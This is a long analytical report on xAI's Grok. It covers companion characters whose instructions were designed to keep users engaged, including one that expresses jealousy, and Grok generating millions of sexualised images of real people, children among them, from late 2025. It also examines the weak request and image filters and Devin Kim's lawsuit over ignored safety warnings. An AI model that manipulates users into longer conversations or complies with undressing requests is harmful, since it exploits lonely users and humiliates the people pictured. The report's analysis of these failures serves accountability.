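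Jealousy is the most revealing part of this because it gives a lonely user a reason to feel guilty about leaving. An adult may want a sexual chatbot, but xAI could have supplied one that was cheerful about his going to bed or seeing his friends. Jealous lovers are stock figures in romance, and some users would choose one. But xAI also told another companion to create a connection that leaves users "breathless and wanting more right now", and one to add a question or a story "if the convo stalls". Together, the instructions look designed to prolong conversations.

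xAI had a measure for exactly this. After Musk left his government post in May 2025, he spent much of his time at xAI's offices, sometimes sleeping there. Two people told the Post that in meeting after meeting he promoted "user active seconds", a figure for how long people spent talking to Grok. Time spent is a reasonable sign of quality for a film and a poor one for an assistant, since a good answer may end the conversation. If a company rewards its staff for seconds, they have a reason to build characters like Ani.

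Sexual role-play was already part of the voice mode in February 2025, so the turn to sexual content began before the waiver and before Musk's return to the office. The Post did not report that Musk personally ordered sexual features, but *Inside Grok's pivot to porn*, Dodds's retelling of the investigation, says he reportedly told engineers to lean into them to keep users hooked. *Sexualized deepfakes from Grok possibly calculated*, by Knobloch at the German news site heise, suggests that xAI may have intended the pictures of real people as well. The Post has strong evidence of a deliberate move into sexual content generally, but it does not show that anybody at xAI planned the undressing of strangers, although management ignored warnings that it could happen.

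According to reporting from January 2026, Musk complained about restrictions on Imagine at a meeting weeks before users began undressing people with Grok, and around the time that the three senior safety employees announced their departures. Gold did not report which restrictions Musk disliked. He had a point about over-refusal if he was complaining that Imagine refused to draw a woman in a swimsuit, but if he wanted looser rules for photographs of real people, his complaint is directly relevant to the undressing that followed.

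### Musk's own rule

Musk responded to the January criticism by writing that Grok's "operating principle" was to obey the laws of any given country or state. "When asked to generate images, it will refuse to produce anything illegal," he wrote. He said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", and that if hostile users tricked it into producing something unexpected, the company would fix the bug immediately. He also said that with NSFW settings on, Grok would allow American users to generate "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", roughly what an R-rated film may show.

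This position is more moderate than the one the second source attributed to him. Musk accepts that Grok should refuse some things, and his distinction between imaginary and real people is sensible, because a picture of an imaginary person doesn't humiliate anyone. But when Musk described how Grok should behave, users had just made a great many sexual pictures of real people with it.

Obeying the law everywhere would also require a large safety programme and the kind of staff that xAI had been losing. A model doesn't automatically comply with the law of every country a request might come from. Staff have to find out what each law forbids, turn it into filters and training, test the result in each country and keep it up to date.

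The law is also an odd place for Musk to draw the line, since he objects to censorship and some laws require it. In the Oversight Board's test, Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer against the king of Thailand, citing Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy. If Grok followed Musk's principle strictly, it would have to refuse a user in Bangkok for the same reason. Meanwhile, some harmful uses of AI are legal in many places, either because lawmakers haven't yet addressed them or because the law bans sharing a picture but not making it. xAI's own acceptable use policy banned pornographic likenesses of real people everywhere, regardless of local law.

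Musk also wanted to hold users responsible, writing on 3 January that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploads it. Free-speech thinkers have traditionally preferred punishing people afterwards to preventing them from speaking. This works reasonably well for libel, but less well when the culprit is anonymous or the victim cannot remove an image from circulation.

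Musk does not regard all AI safety as censorship. In April 2026, at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, he presented himself as defending humanity against dangerous AI. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, implied that Musk was more afraid of AI whenever someone else was in charge. As opposing counsel, Savitt had a motive to make Musk look insincere. But Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) reports that Musk also tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial. The most likely explanation is that he uses "safety" in two senses, and approves of preventing catastrophe but distrusts limits on content. Devin Kim's allegation that Musk expected proper safety testing fits this reading.

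### Belief, growth or both

Free speech and growth are both possible motives for loosening Grok's restrictions. Before Grok offered sexual content, Musk had complained publicly about "woke" AI, and xAI had launched Grok as an edgy alternative. But Musk also made a commercial argument in August 2025, when he posted that "spicy mode" had helped new technologies such as VHS, the home video format, to succeed.

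xAI certainly needed users. Before January 2026, Grok usually ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT among free apps in Apple's store. SpaceX's AI business was also very expensive, with an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 and another $2.5 billion in the first three months of 2026.

Grok became more popular after the scandal over the undressed pictures. Average daily downloads from 1 to 19 January were 72% higher than on the same days of December, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower published by the Post. Grok entered Apple's top ten, and Dodds found it at number six in the United States in early February. Musk boasted of reaching first place "in one country after another".

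These numbers cover the period after the restrictions failed, so they can't establish what Musk intended months earlier. They may not even show that sexual pictures attracted the new users, since news coverage made Grok famous and some people must have downloaded it out of curiosity. A good product can also attract users. Grok 3 reached the top of the App Store in February 2025 after a launch that impressed computer scientists, though Grok was far down the rankings again by the spring. The companions didn't do much for its ranking either, since Dodds called number six "a massive improvement since December", when Ani had already been available for five months.

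Some of the January gain may have lasted, since monthly users of Grok's features rose by nearly a third in the first quarter of 2026. But Grok still lagged far behind its rivals in usage and popularity that May, according to *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026). SpaceX had also set aside $530 million for possible losses in lawsuits, partly because of complaints about sexualised images, according to WIRED's *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*.

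To separate the two motives, one has to look for cases in which they point in different directions:

| Test | If belief in free speech drove it | If growth drove it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does xAI allow speech that embarrasses Musk? | Yes | Only if it attracts users | Mostly yes: in February 2025 it withdrew the order to ignore his critics, and Grok told Fortune that he amplifies disinformation |
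| Did xAI add devices to hold attention? | No reason to | Yes | Yes: "user active seconds" and the companions' instructions |
| Does xAI keep a permissive feature that loses money? | Yes | No | Unknown, since SpaceX has not published earnings or legal costs for each mode |
| Did xAI study the effect on usage before it loosened a rule? | No need to | Probably | Unknown |

The first two answers suggest that each motive shaped a different part of the product. Grok's openness about politics seems to come from conviction, because it extends to criticism of its owner. The jealous companions seem designed for growth, because free speech doesn't require a chatbot to act hurt when the user leaves. The motive behind the image tools is the hardest to judge, because Musk could have disliked their restrictions for either reason. A record of what he said at that meeting, or of any usage forecasts that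 staff showed him, would be better evidence than anything now public.

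## The image generator and the sexualised pictures of real people

The second source's claim of "zero safety whatsoever" covered the image model as well as the chatbot. xAI has published much less about how it tests image generation than about how it tests text, but wide public use showed how the image model behaved. In December 2025 the company made its image editor available to everyone on X, and within days users were making sexualised pictures of strangers with it.

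### From the merger to the block

A worker on Grok's image generator told Siddiqui and colleagues that requests to "undress" someone had been common since the spring of 2025. That June, a post on X about Grok altering photographs of real women got more than 27 million views.

In December xAI added its image-editing tools to X, so anyone with an account could edit a picture. Musk announced that users could do this with one click. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) dates the sharp rise in use to 29 December.

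Musk joined in on 31 December, sharing a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body superimposed on it. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted 311,762 images from Grok in the nine days before these posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December, about fourteen times as many. Musk's posts probably don't explain all of that increase. The Center's total starts two days earlier and is about 200,000 images higher, so more than half of the 311,762 probably appeared on 29 and 30 December, when the number of images was already rising.

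xAI said nothing for days. On 2 January Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reported that neither the company nor Musk had acknowledged the problem. Grok's account had posted an apology for a picture of two girls, aged roughly 12 to 16, in sexualised clothing, but only because a user had asked the chatbot to write one. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, quoted another post from the account, about "lapses in safeguards" that "we" were urgently fixing. Since the model writes the account's replies, such posts are poor evidence of what xAI's engineers had found or were doing.

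X introduced the first restriction on 8 or 9 January (reports differ), limiting image creation through Grok's account to paying users. The number of pictures fell sharply, but subscribers could still make pictures of strangers undressed, and critics accused the company of charging for the abuse. Futurism, citing WIRED, reported that Grok's website continued to make graphic sexual pictures for free, some of which appeared to show children.

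On 14 January X announced a ban on anyone asking Grok's account for "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis", in the wording quoted by Conger and colleagues. Siddiqui and colleagues described a narrower block that applied only "in jurisdictions where such content is illegal" and that xAI would also apply in the Grok app. The two descriptions probably refer to different ways of reaching Grok, with the stricter rule for the public account.

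### What users could still make

The public account mostly followed the new rule. Conger and colleagues found that it ignored requests for bikinis but still put women into leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The app and the website followed the rule less closely. Post reporters found that Americans could still make the forbidden pictures in the app, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* also noted reports that the app was still undressing real people. According to Indicator, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks down CSAM, said people had used the app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

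The block therefore worked best where outsiders could see the results. All published counts rely on pictures Grok posted on X, and nobody outside the company can count what people make privately in the app.

Later tests found that the problem was smaller, or at least less visible, but had not gone away. Reuters found that Grok would still sexualise people even when the user said the people pictured had not consented. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) mentioned those tests in October without dating them, so they may have been run much earlier in the year. In June, *X’s Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported new research in which users could still produce deepfake nudes.

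In September, The New York Times and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection published findings about CSAM on X, and two accounts of them disagree about Grok. Hutchinson (2026), in *X continues to host CSAM content*, reported that the chatbot was still generating banned material. PCWPlus' *Bármit is mond Elon Musk*, a Hungarian article published the same day, reported that X had already restricted Grok more tightly and that the remaining problem was what users posted. Both would be right if Grok still generated banned material, but much less often than in January.

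### Why X's existing filters missed them

X mainly looked for CSAM by comparing pictures with a database of known illegal ones. The software reduces each picture to a short code and checks whether the database contains the same code or a very similar one. This works well for old material that people keep sharing. But a picture that Grok has just made is not in any database, and neither is the ordinary photograph it was made from. If somebody reports the new picture and an analyst adds it to the database, the software can detect later copies, but only after other people have seen the picture.

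A filter on requests would have caught a lot. For *Grok Unleashed*, a study for the nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and 20,000 of its pictures from 25 December to 1 January. Words such as "her", "put", "remove", "bikini" and "clothing" were prominent in the requests for images. Users also asked openly for extremist pictures. One wrote "Replace the Reich flag with the ISIS flag". Bouchaud concluded that xAI's filtering of requests was insufficient. Even a crude list of banned words would have stopped users who made no effort to avoid obvious terms. Others would have got around it, since some of the pictures showed women wearing only dental floss or transparent tape, which a list of words for underwear would not cover.

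X could also have checked whether the person calling on Grok had written the original post, which requires no analysis of words or pictures. About 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. These figures cover all mentions of Grok, at least a quarter of which asked for an image. A rule that only the person who posted a photograph could ask Grok to change the clothing in it would have been simple to enforce. A determined user could have saved the photograph and posted it himself, but that takes more effort and puts the post under his own name.

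The third option was to check each finished picture before posting it. Outsiders did this afterwards with AI models that anyone could use. The Times used one model to find women and another to identify sexual images, while Bouchaud used a small Google model. xAI could have run a similar check on every picture, though it would have made mistakes. A filter that catches 95% of three million sexualised pictures still misses 150,000, and it would also block some ordinary beach photographs. It would have even more difficulty telling a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old.

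Each failure was worse because Grok posted the picture publicly on X, often under the victim's own photograph, where her friends and followers would see it and other users could learn what to type. Most image tools give the picture to the user privately, and the user must then decide whether to share it. Bouchaud describes teenagers who posted photographs of themselves and asked Grok for harmless edits, such as making them appear as a ballerina. Men in the replies then asked Grok to put them in bikinis and sexual poses, and Grok complied. Only 6% of the pictures in the sample showed recognisable public figures, so most of the people were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

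David Thiel, formerly of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told the Post that Grok was "completely unlike" any other image-altering service. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, hosted 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023. At the rate the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated, Grok made that many sexualised pictures in under four hours, though a still picture takes far less work than a video.

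### Counting the pictures

The best-known figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which estimated that the image generator produced three million sexualised images in the eleven days from 29 December to 8 January. Its researchers took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million pictures. An AI tool classified 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, as sexualised, which scales up to about three million. To find sexualised images of children, the researchers used an AI-assisted process and then checked by eye that the person was clearly under 18. They found 101 in the sample, about one in 200, which gives an estimate of 23,338 for the whole period.

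Over the eleven days, Grok posted an average of about 11,400 sexualised images an hour, or 190 a minute. These included 23,338 sexualised images of children, an average of one every 41 seconds.

Because the sample is so large, chance could move the estimate of three million by only about 1% either way. Errors by the AI tool could move it more. The Center reports an F1 score of 95% for the tool. This score combines the share of flagged pictures that really were sexualised with the share of sexualised pictures that the tool found. The true figure would be about 2.7 million if all the tool's errors were false alarms, and about 3.3 million if they were all missed pictures.

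The number for children is much less certain because it rests on only 101 pictures. Sampling error alone gives a plausible range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, or one picture every 34 to 50 seconds. The true number could be lower, judging by Bouchaud's data. Among 20,000 pictures, mostly from before the peak, a manual check found 30 of young women or girls in minimal clothing. The same share of 4.6 million would be about 7,000. But Bouchaud did not claim that the sample was representative, and the Center's definition also covered sexual poses and situations. It is safe to say that there were thousands of such pictures, and 23,000 is the best single estimate.

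The other published counts look contradictory until one compares what they measured:

| Count | Period | What it covers | Sexualised images per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Men, women and children, including anyone in swimwear or underwear | 11,400 |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Women only, counted cautiously | 8,300 |
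| Genevieve Oh, independent researcher | 24 hours in early January | Sexualised pictures among those Oh collected | 6,700 |
| Copyleaks | 31 December | Clearly nonconsensual pictures in the stream it watched | 60 |

The Times found that at least 41% of Grok's pictures, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the scantily dressed people appeared to be women. Applying that share to the Center's 65% gives 53%, so the Times' exclusion of men explains about half the gap between the two studies. The rest presumably comes from the Times' stricter definition of what is sexual.

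Oh's figure of 6,700 sexualised images an hour was widely repeated, including in Intelligibberish's *When AI Safety Teams Quit*, on an anonymous website. Oh also calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised, according to TechSpot. Together, these figures imply about 7,900 images an hour in total, while the Times' total implies about 20,000. Oh therefore probably saw less than half of what Grok posted, and the true rate was higher. The "more than 1 million" that TechCrunch and the OECD monitor attached to the former employees' accounts is a safe minimum, well below the estimates in both large studies.

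None of the large counts measures consent. The Center did not look at the requests or the original photographs, so its count of three million includes pictures of imaginary people, people who asked for them and people who were already in swimwear. It is therefore not a count of victims. The Center is also a campaign group that Musk sued in 2023, and the two are still in court, but the Times reached a figure of similar size with its own method.

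### The warnings

Two people told the Post that safety teams at X had repeatedly warned managers, in meetings and in messages, that users could make sexual images of children or celebrities with the AI tools, and that such images might be illegal. This is almost exactly what happened. No published document confirms the warnings, but if some were sent as messages, a court could find out whether xAI and X kept or deleted them.

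The worker on the image generator estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of the undressing requests. This is one person's impression, and xAI may have sent workers an unusual selection of requests. The estimate covers the months before the editor reached everyone on X. If it is roughly right, users could easily get around a refusal by rewording the request and trying again.

Managers had other ways to learn about such material. In September 2025, at least twelve employees said they had encountered explicit or illegal material while labelling data, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI under fire* (2025), and the company had recently told staff to report illegal cases directly to their managers. South Korea's Herald Business reports that nonconsensual pornography made from photographs of real people disturbed some engineers. It also says the safety team had about six people in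 late 2025 and shrank afterwards. This count is higher than the Post's two or three, perhaps because it includes product safety staff.

### Missing, weak or overruled?

"Zero" is not quite right even for the image model. Grok seems to have refused some requests, and xAI's acceptable use policy banned pornographic likenesses of real people. Mike Masnick wrote on the blog Techdirt in July 2026 that X also reported some users who made CSAM, and that a number of arrests followed, some of them based on those reports. But a report to the police comes after the picture has been made, and a policy that the software does not enforce depends on users choosing to follow it.

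X's remedy is the strongest evidence against the company. Sixteen days after the wave began, Grok's public account could ignore requests for bikinis. If engineers could build that so quickly under pressure, they could have built it before the December launch. Perhaps nobody foresaw millions of pictures, but the June post and the warnings from X's staff gave the company good reason to expect that people would try to make them.

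The claim that somebody overruled the safeguards is stronger, because it means that one person proposed or built a limit and another with more authority refused it. Managers who ignored the warnings come close to this, as does Musk's complaint about restrictions on the image tools, weeks before the wave. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built". These are different failures, and the 90% estimate helps to distinguish them. If Grok was already undressing people on request in the spring of 2025, Musk's complaint the following winter cannot explain why no limit stopped it. More likely, xAI never built a working limit, and managers still didn't add one after their colleagues warned them. They had little reason to, because Musk wanted growth from sexual content.

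xAI was not alone in loosening its rules. David Evan Harris, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, told the Post that limits on realistic pictures of real people were coming down across the industry as companies tried to show growth. But other companies had not connected such a tool to a public social network and let everyone use it for free.

The second source's claim about the image model is therefore exaggerated but mostly true for pictures of real adults up to mid-January. It fits less well for pictures of children, because xAI did have filters against CSAM for its text models and said that it forbade such material everywhere, though those protections failed thousands of times. The January block was already in force on Grok's public account when The Verge published the quotation, but nobody knows when the second source left the company, so he may have gone before the block began.

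### Where the cases stand

As of early December 2026, no regulator or court is known to have ruled on xAI's internal safeguards.

The British case has moved furthest in public. Ofcom, the communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself (RTTNews). It opened a formal investigation on 12 January and kept it open after the block, which it called a "welcome development" (CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*). In February and March, Ofcom's researchers tested Grok on X with their own accounts (Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*).

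Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, contains no results from those tests. Ofcom had found that some accounts without a verified age could see pornography on X, but this was not directly related to the Grok reports, and X fixed the problem. Ofcom then stopped investigating X's duties on children's access to harmful content, without making findings on them, and continued to investigate its duties on illegal content, including intimate images and CSAM. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and hear X's response before deciding. It had not issued a notice by the October update, and promised a further update before the end of the year. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

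Ofcom is investigating X, not the Grok app. British law treats an AI picture shared on a social network like any other post. The law firm Katten explains that the law does not cover a chatbot that does not let users interact with one another, does not search multiple websites and cannot generate pornography. The Grok app searches the web and makes sexual content, so this exclusion probably does not apply to it. The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, has a separate investigation.

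The European Commission opened its case in late January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to look for risks in their own services and reduce them. Vergnolle, an academic, examined the three annual risk reports that X has produced under the Act and found that none mentioned Grok as a possible risk. One classed the spread of CSAM on X as a "low risk item" and its controls as "managed". xAI might have assessed the editor in an internal document, but the law required X to assess its risks in writing, and in Vergnolle's view that assessment should have covered Grok, either as part of X or as a closely related system. The investigation was still pending on 3 December, and the Commission has yet to decide whether Vergnolle is right.

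By March, French prosecutors suspected Musk of having encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites. That is hard to prove, because Musk's bikini picture could as easily have been a joke. California's attorney general opened an investigation in January, with no publicly known outcome so far. India, Malaysia, Australia and Brazil also began inquiries.

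Several of the people in the pictures have sued. Ashley St. Clair sued in January, alleging negligence, PBS reported. Other plaintiffs allege that xAI failed to install "industry-standard guardrails", and a lawsuit reported in September accuses it of training Grok on CSAM. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal messages, so the victims' cases may be the most likely way for the warnings to become public. xAI has meanwhile sued one of its own users over CSAM made with Grok. That suit fits Musk's view that users are responsible for what they request, and it may also help xAI argue that the company isn't responsible.

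The newest rule is a European ban on AI systems that make such pictures, in force since 2 December (European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026)). Companies that break it risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Providers may not put an AI system on the market without adequate technical safeguards against this material, such as abuse detection (Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026)). An image generator therefore cannot legally be sold in Europe without the kind of check that the second source said was missing.

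However, the ban might not have covered most of the January pictures. For adults, it applies to realistic images, made without explicit consent, that show an identifiable person's "intimate parts" or show that person in "sexually explicit activities" (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A picture of someone in a transparent bikini is probably covered, but one of someone in an ordinary bikini may not be, and a great many users had asked Grok for ordinary bikinis.

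## Devin Kim's lawsuit and the New York hearing

Devin Kim sued xAI and SpaceX on 9 June 2026 in the Superior Court of Santa Clara County, California, three days before SpaceX's planned share sale. Unlike The Verge's two sources, he gave his account of xAI under his own name, and he included dates and the names of people who could contradict him.

Kim's allegations fill most of the 18 pages of *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight wrote. A complaint gives only one side's account. The lawyers signed this one, Kim did not swear to it, and California law generally protects court papers from libel suits. It is worth taking seriously because it is specific. xAI should have emails, reports and calendar entries for many of the events Kim describes, so if he invented them, the company is well placed to show it.

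### From research tools to the safety team

Kim worked at Amazon and then at Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. At Scale AI, he led a project that helped OpenAI train systems to detect violent and pornographic material. Before taking the job at xAI, he asked to discuss safety with the cofounder Guodong Zhang and with Dan Hendrycks, the company's safety adviser. He joined in April 2024, when xAI had about thirty employees, and at first reported directly to Musk.

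Kim built Starfleet Academy, the platform xAI's AI tutors use to review Grok's answers. In December 2024 the company put him in charge of research tools, and the cofounder Jimmy Ba became his supervisor. Kim then led the creation of Nebula, a system that researchers used to inspect the models' behaviour and compare test results. In July 2025, after the "MechaHitler" posts, he moved full-time to the AI safety team.

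He was therefore well placed to know how xAI tested its models, but he spent only about two months on the safety team. He left five months before The Verge's article, so he has no first-hand knowledge of the company in early 2026.

Kim cannot be The Verge's first source, who left in 2026. He is probably not the second either, because the second source's opinion of Musk is almost the opposite of Kim's. Kim's account is therefore probably separate, although he and his lawyers had four months to read the article before they filed.

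### The warnings

Kim complained mainly that Grok treated some racial groups worse than others and that it might give people usable instructions for bombs or biological weapons.

| Date | What Kim says he did | Whom he told or worked with |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Complained that safety had too few resources, after xAI released an image generator | Hendrycks and Ba |
| January 2025 | Warned that Grok could help with bombs or biological weapons | Hendrycks and Ba |
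| June 2025 | Began to study Grok's political bias and its treatment of racial groups | Hendrycks, with approval from Keiran Paster, who led a research team |
| July 2025 | Proposed stronger tests for biological risk and more training to refuse | Paster |
| August 2025 | Wrote a report on discrimination by the model | The legal department, Zhang, Ba and Alex Pan of the safety team |
| 12 September 2025 | Gave an update on the safety project | Musk |

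Kim's request for "stronger" biological tests implies that xAI already had some. Kim also names a safety team and one of its members. So even Kim, the named witness most critical of xAI, contradicts the second source's claim of "zero safety" if it is taken literally.

According to Kim, Ba opposed all of this. In the autumn of 2024, Ba allegedly said that "AI will kill us all anyway" and that he only wanted to reach superintelligence quickly. The remark could have been gallows humour, which is common among AI researchers. Ba's alleged response when Kim, Hendrycks and others asked for more safeguards, "AI safety is useless," is harder to explain away. Kim also alleges that Ba resisted adding guardrails to Grok 4 shortly before its release.

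The allegation about Grok Code 1, a coding model, is more serious because it involves deceiving a regulator, or trying to. In August 2025 Ba allegedly misrepresented aspects of the model to avoid testing that European law required, and indicated that he would rather release an unsafe model than a poor one. Musk "ultimately had to intervene", the lawyers wrote. They did not specify which law they meant, what Ba misrepresented or to whom. They most likely meant the EU's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August and require developers of the most powerful ones to test them for serious risks. Kim does not claim to have complained about this episode himself, so the allegation mainly serves to show what kind of manager Ba was.

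Kim's lawyers also argue that later scandals proved him right, but this is only partly convincing. They blame "MechaHitler" on clumsy instructions that xAI had added to counter a bias Kim had warned about. xAI also blamed instructions, though it described them as old ones, so the two explanations overlap. The connection with the sexualised pictures is much weaker. Kim had complained about limited resources after the release of an image generator, but the complaint contains no warning from him that users would undress people with it. His lawyers don't say which racial groups Grok treated worse, or by how much, so outsiders can't judge how serious his main finding was.

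### The dismissal

Kim met with Musk on Friday, 12 September. Musk allegedly said he had asked Ba to name a single rubric, or scoring guide, that xAI used to evaluate its models, and that Ba could not. Kim and Hendrycks planned to demonstrate their results to the company's leaders the following week.

On Monday evening Ba took Kim to an interview room, told him that the safety project was "not working out" and fired him. Kim phoned Hendrycks during the meeting. Hendrycks objected that the dismissal had no basis, and Ba had Kim end the call. Later that night, Hendrycks allegedly told Kim that he had argued with Ba again and that Ba kept changing his reason for the firing. Kim messaged Musk to ask for his job back but got no answer.

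Hendrycks is the most important witness, because he heard part of the meeting and spoke to Ba afterwards. He isn't neutral, since his organisation, the Center for AI Safety, announced Kim as its president the week before the lawsuit, as Claims Journal noted. But he was xAI's adviser at the time of the meeting and had publicly defended its testing of Grok 4 two months earlier, so he had not been looking for a dispute with the company.

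Kim did not complain in public when he left. *xAI fired an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety* (Bellan, 2026) reprints the beginning of a post from 3 October 2025 in which he announced that September had been his last month and praised the systems his team had built. It reads like an ordinary friendly goodbye. If Ba had fired him less than three weeks earlier, as Kim alleges, the warm farewell posts of other staff, including Norman Mu's, are even weaker evidence of how those people left.

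xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond when Reuters and TechCrunch asked about the lawsuit. Bellan also contacted Ba, who is not known to have replied there or anywhere else. Ba may have a good answer, for example that Kim had managed the project badly, but so far the public has only Kim's version of what happened in that room.

### What Kim has to prove

California employers can normally dismiss someone for any reason or none, but Kim relies on exceptions to that rule. His main claim is retaliation under section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which forbids companies from punishing employees for reporting what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. The report can be internal, to a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate, so Kim can rely on what he told Ba, Musk and the legal department.

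To win, he must show that:

1. he reported something that he had reasonable cause to believe was illegal, and
2. his report contributed to xAI's decision to dismiss him.

If he shows both, xAI can still avoid liability by proving that it would have dismissed him anyway for a legitimate reason. The law deliberately makes this hard by requiring "clear and convincing" evidence, which means more than showing that the company's account is slightly more likely than the employee's.

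Kim looks most vulnerable on the question of illegality. This section protects an employee who warns that a product is dangerous only if he reasonably thinks the danger involves breaking a law. For the weapons warnings, his lawyers cite a federal statute against giving people bomb-making information knowing that they intend to use it for a violent crime, but a chatbot company seldom knows what a user intends. Kim does not have to prove that xAI broke this law, only that he had good grounds to think so, but xAI can argue that he was giving an opinion about risk. For the discrimination report, the lawyers quote a passage of California's Government Code, according to which nobody "should be discriminated against" in the design or use of AI systems. This is worded as a principle, and it is unclear what it forbids a private company to do. Kim sent this report to the legal department, which helps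 him because it suggests that he saw a legal problem before he hired lawyers.

Kim's case is stronger on the connection between his reports and his dismissal. Since 2024, California has presumed retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, though the employer can rebut the presumption. Ba fired Kim about a month after the written report and three days after the meeting with Musk. Ba's alleged explanation mentioned the safety project. If Ba did keep changing his reasons, a jury may well conclude that none of them was the real one.

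Kim also says xAI dismissed him partly to stop his shares from vesting, or becoming his to keep. This slightly complicates his account, because saving money is a different motive from punishing him for speaking up. But xAI could have had both motives, and the statute requires only that his reports contributed to the dismissal.

Kim's wrongful discharge claim is based on much the same facts. California courts allow such claims when a dismissal violates an important public policy, such as encouraging employees to report crimes, and a jury can award punitive damages on top of lost pay. His other claims are a second retaliation claim, unfair competition, and breach of the duty of good faith implied in every contract. Kim wants a jury trial and has not specified an amount.

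No ruling or settlement is publicly known. Defendants in California usually have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so xAI has probably filed an answer by now, but the press does not seem to have covered it.

### Ba, Musk and the blame

Press reports had described Ba as the leader of xAI's safety efforts, whereas Kim calls him a "vocal opponent" of them. Both descriptions can be right, because an executive may be responsible for work he considers pointless, and Kim's account depends on Ba having had power over the safety project. If the account is true, the safety team was small and weak partly because Ba wanted it that way. Kim's lawyers also wrote that after his dismissal "most of the safety team left xAI". This is the strongest support from a named source for the first source's "dead org" claim, although Kim was no longer there to see it.

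Kim says that Musk expected the company to obey the law and test its models properly, and that Ba disobeyed him. The second source, by contrast, blamed Musk himself.

Kim and the second source may be describing different kinds of safety. Kim wanted tests for weapons and racial bias, while the second source seems to have meant limits on what Grok would say or draw. They may also be describing different periods, since Musk reportedly complained about restrictions on the image tools some months after Kim left.

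Bellan remarked that the lawsuit doesn't implicate Musk in the lack of safety, and that is true of most of it. But in the passage about "MechaHitler", which resembles the second source's account, Kim's lawyers wrote that Musk's stated goal was for the models to reject anything he perceived as "woke", and that xAI changed Grok's instructions instead of fixing the underlying bias.

They had tactical reasons to be gentle with Musk elsewhere. A company is responsible for what a senior manager does at work, so Kim can win without showing that Musk did anything wrong. Blaming Ba alone also supplies a motive. If Kim was about to show Musk that Ba had disobeyed orders, Ba had a reason to get rid of him that week. If Ba merely disagreed with Kim, he could have kept ignoring him, as he allegedly had for nine months. A settlement is also easier to reach when the blame falls on someone who has left the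 company rather than on the man who controls it.

Kim's description of Musk could still be true. He had worked for Musk directly and met him three days before the dismissal. But his examples are weak evidence of Musk's concern. Musk intervened over Grok Code 1, though the lawyers do not say what he did, and he asked Ba about rubrics, which measure a model's quality as well as its safety.

Musk owned the company and could also have hired twenty safety researchers or taken the safety work away from Ba. Instead, if Kim is right, he left it for at least nine months with Ba, who called it useless, and then ignored a message from the engineer who had lost his job over it. That is a different fault from wanting an "unhinged" chatbot, but the results would have looked similar to users.

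### The hearing in New York

Kim spoke publicly on 16 October 2026, before the technology committee of the New York City Council. The council was working on several AI bills, and its Speaker, Julie Menin, had written to the heads of five AI companies in mid-September to ask for testimony. Meta agreed. *'These firms owe it to the public'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed only under threat of a subpoena (an order to appear). SpaceXAI did not answer, and the council subpoenaed it on 28 September.

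SpaceXAI missed the hearing on 5 October, which the other four attended. Bot Mutiny's *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (2026), citing CNBC, reported that the company agreed to testify after the council announced that it would ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. The order would have allowed Musk to appear in person. The company sent Gabriela Castillo Madrid, its senior manager of global government affairs.

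Kim testified that only three of the company's 200 technical employees (1.5%) worked on AI safety training in his time there, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. "Safety training" may leave out people who tested models or built filters, and Kim may have counted himself, since he ended his time at xAI on the safety team. His figure agrees with The Washington Post's figure of two or three people for most of 2025. His testimony is useful corroboration from a named witness, unless he was also one of the people the Post interviewed.

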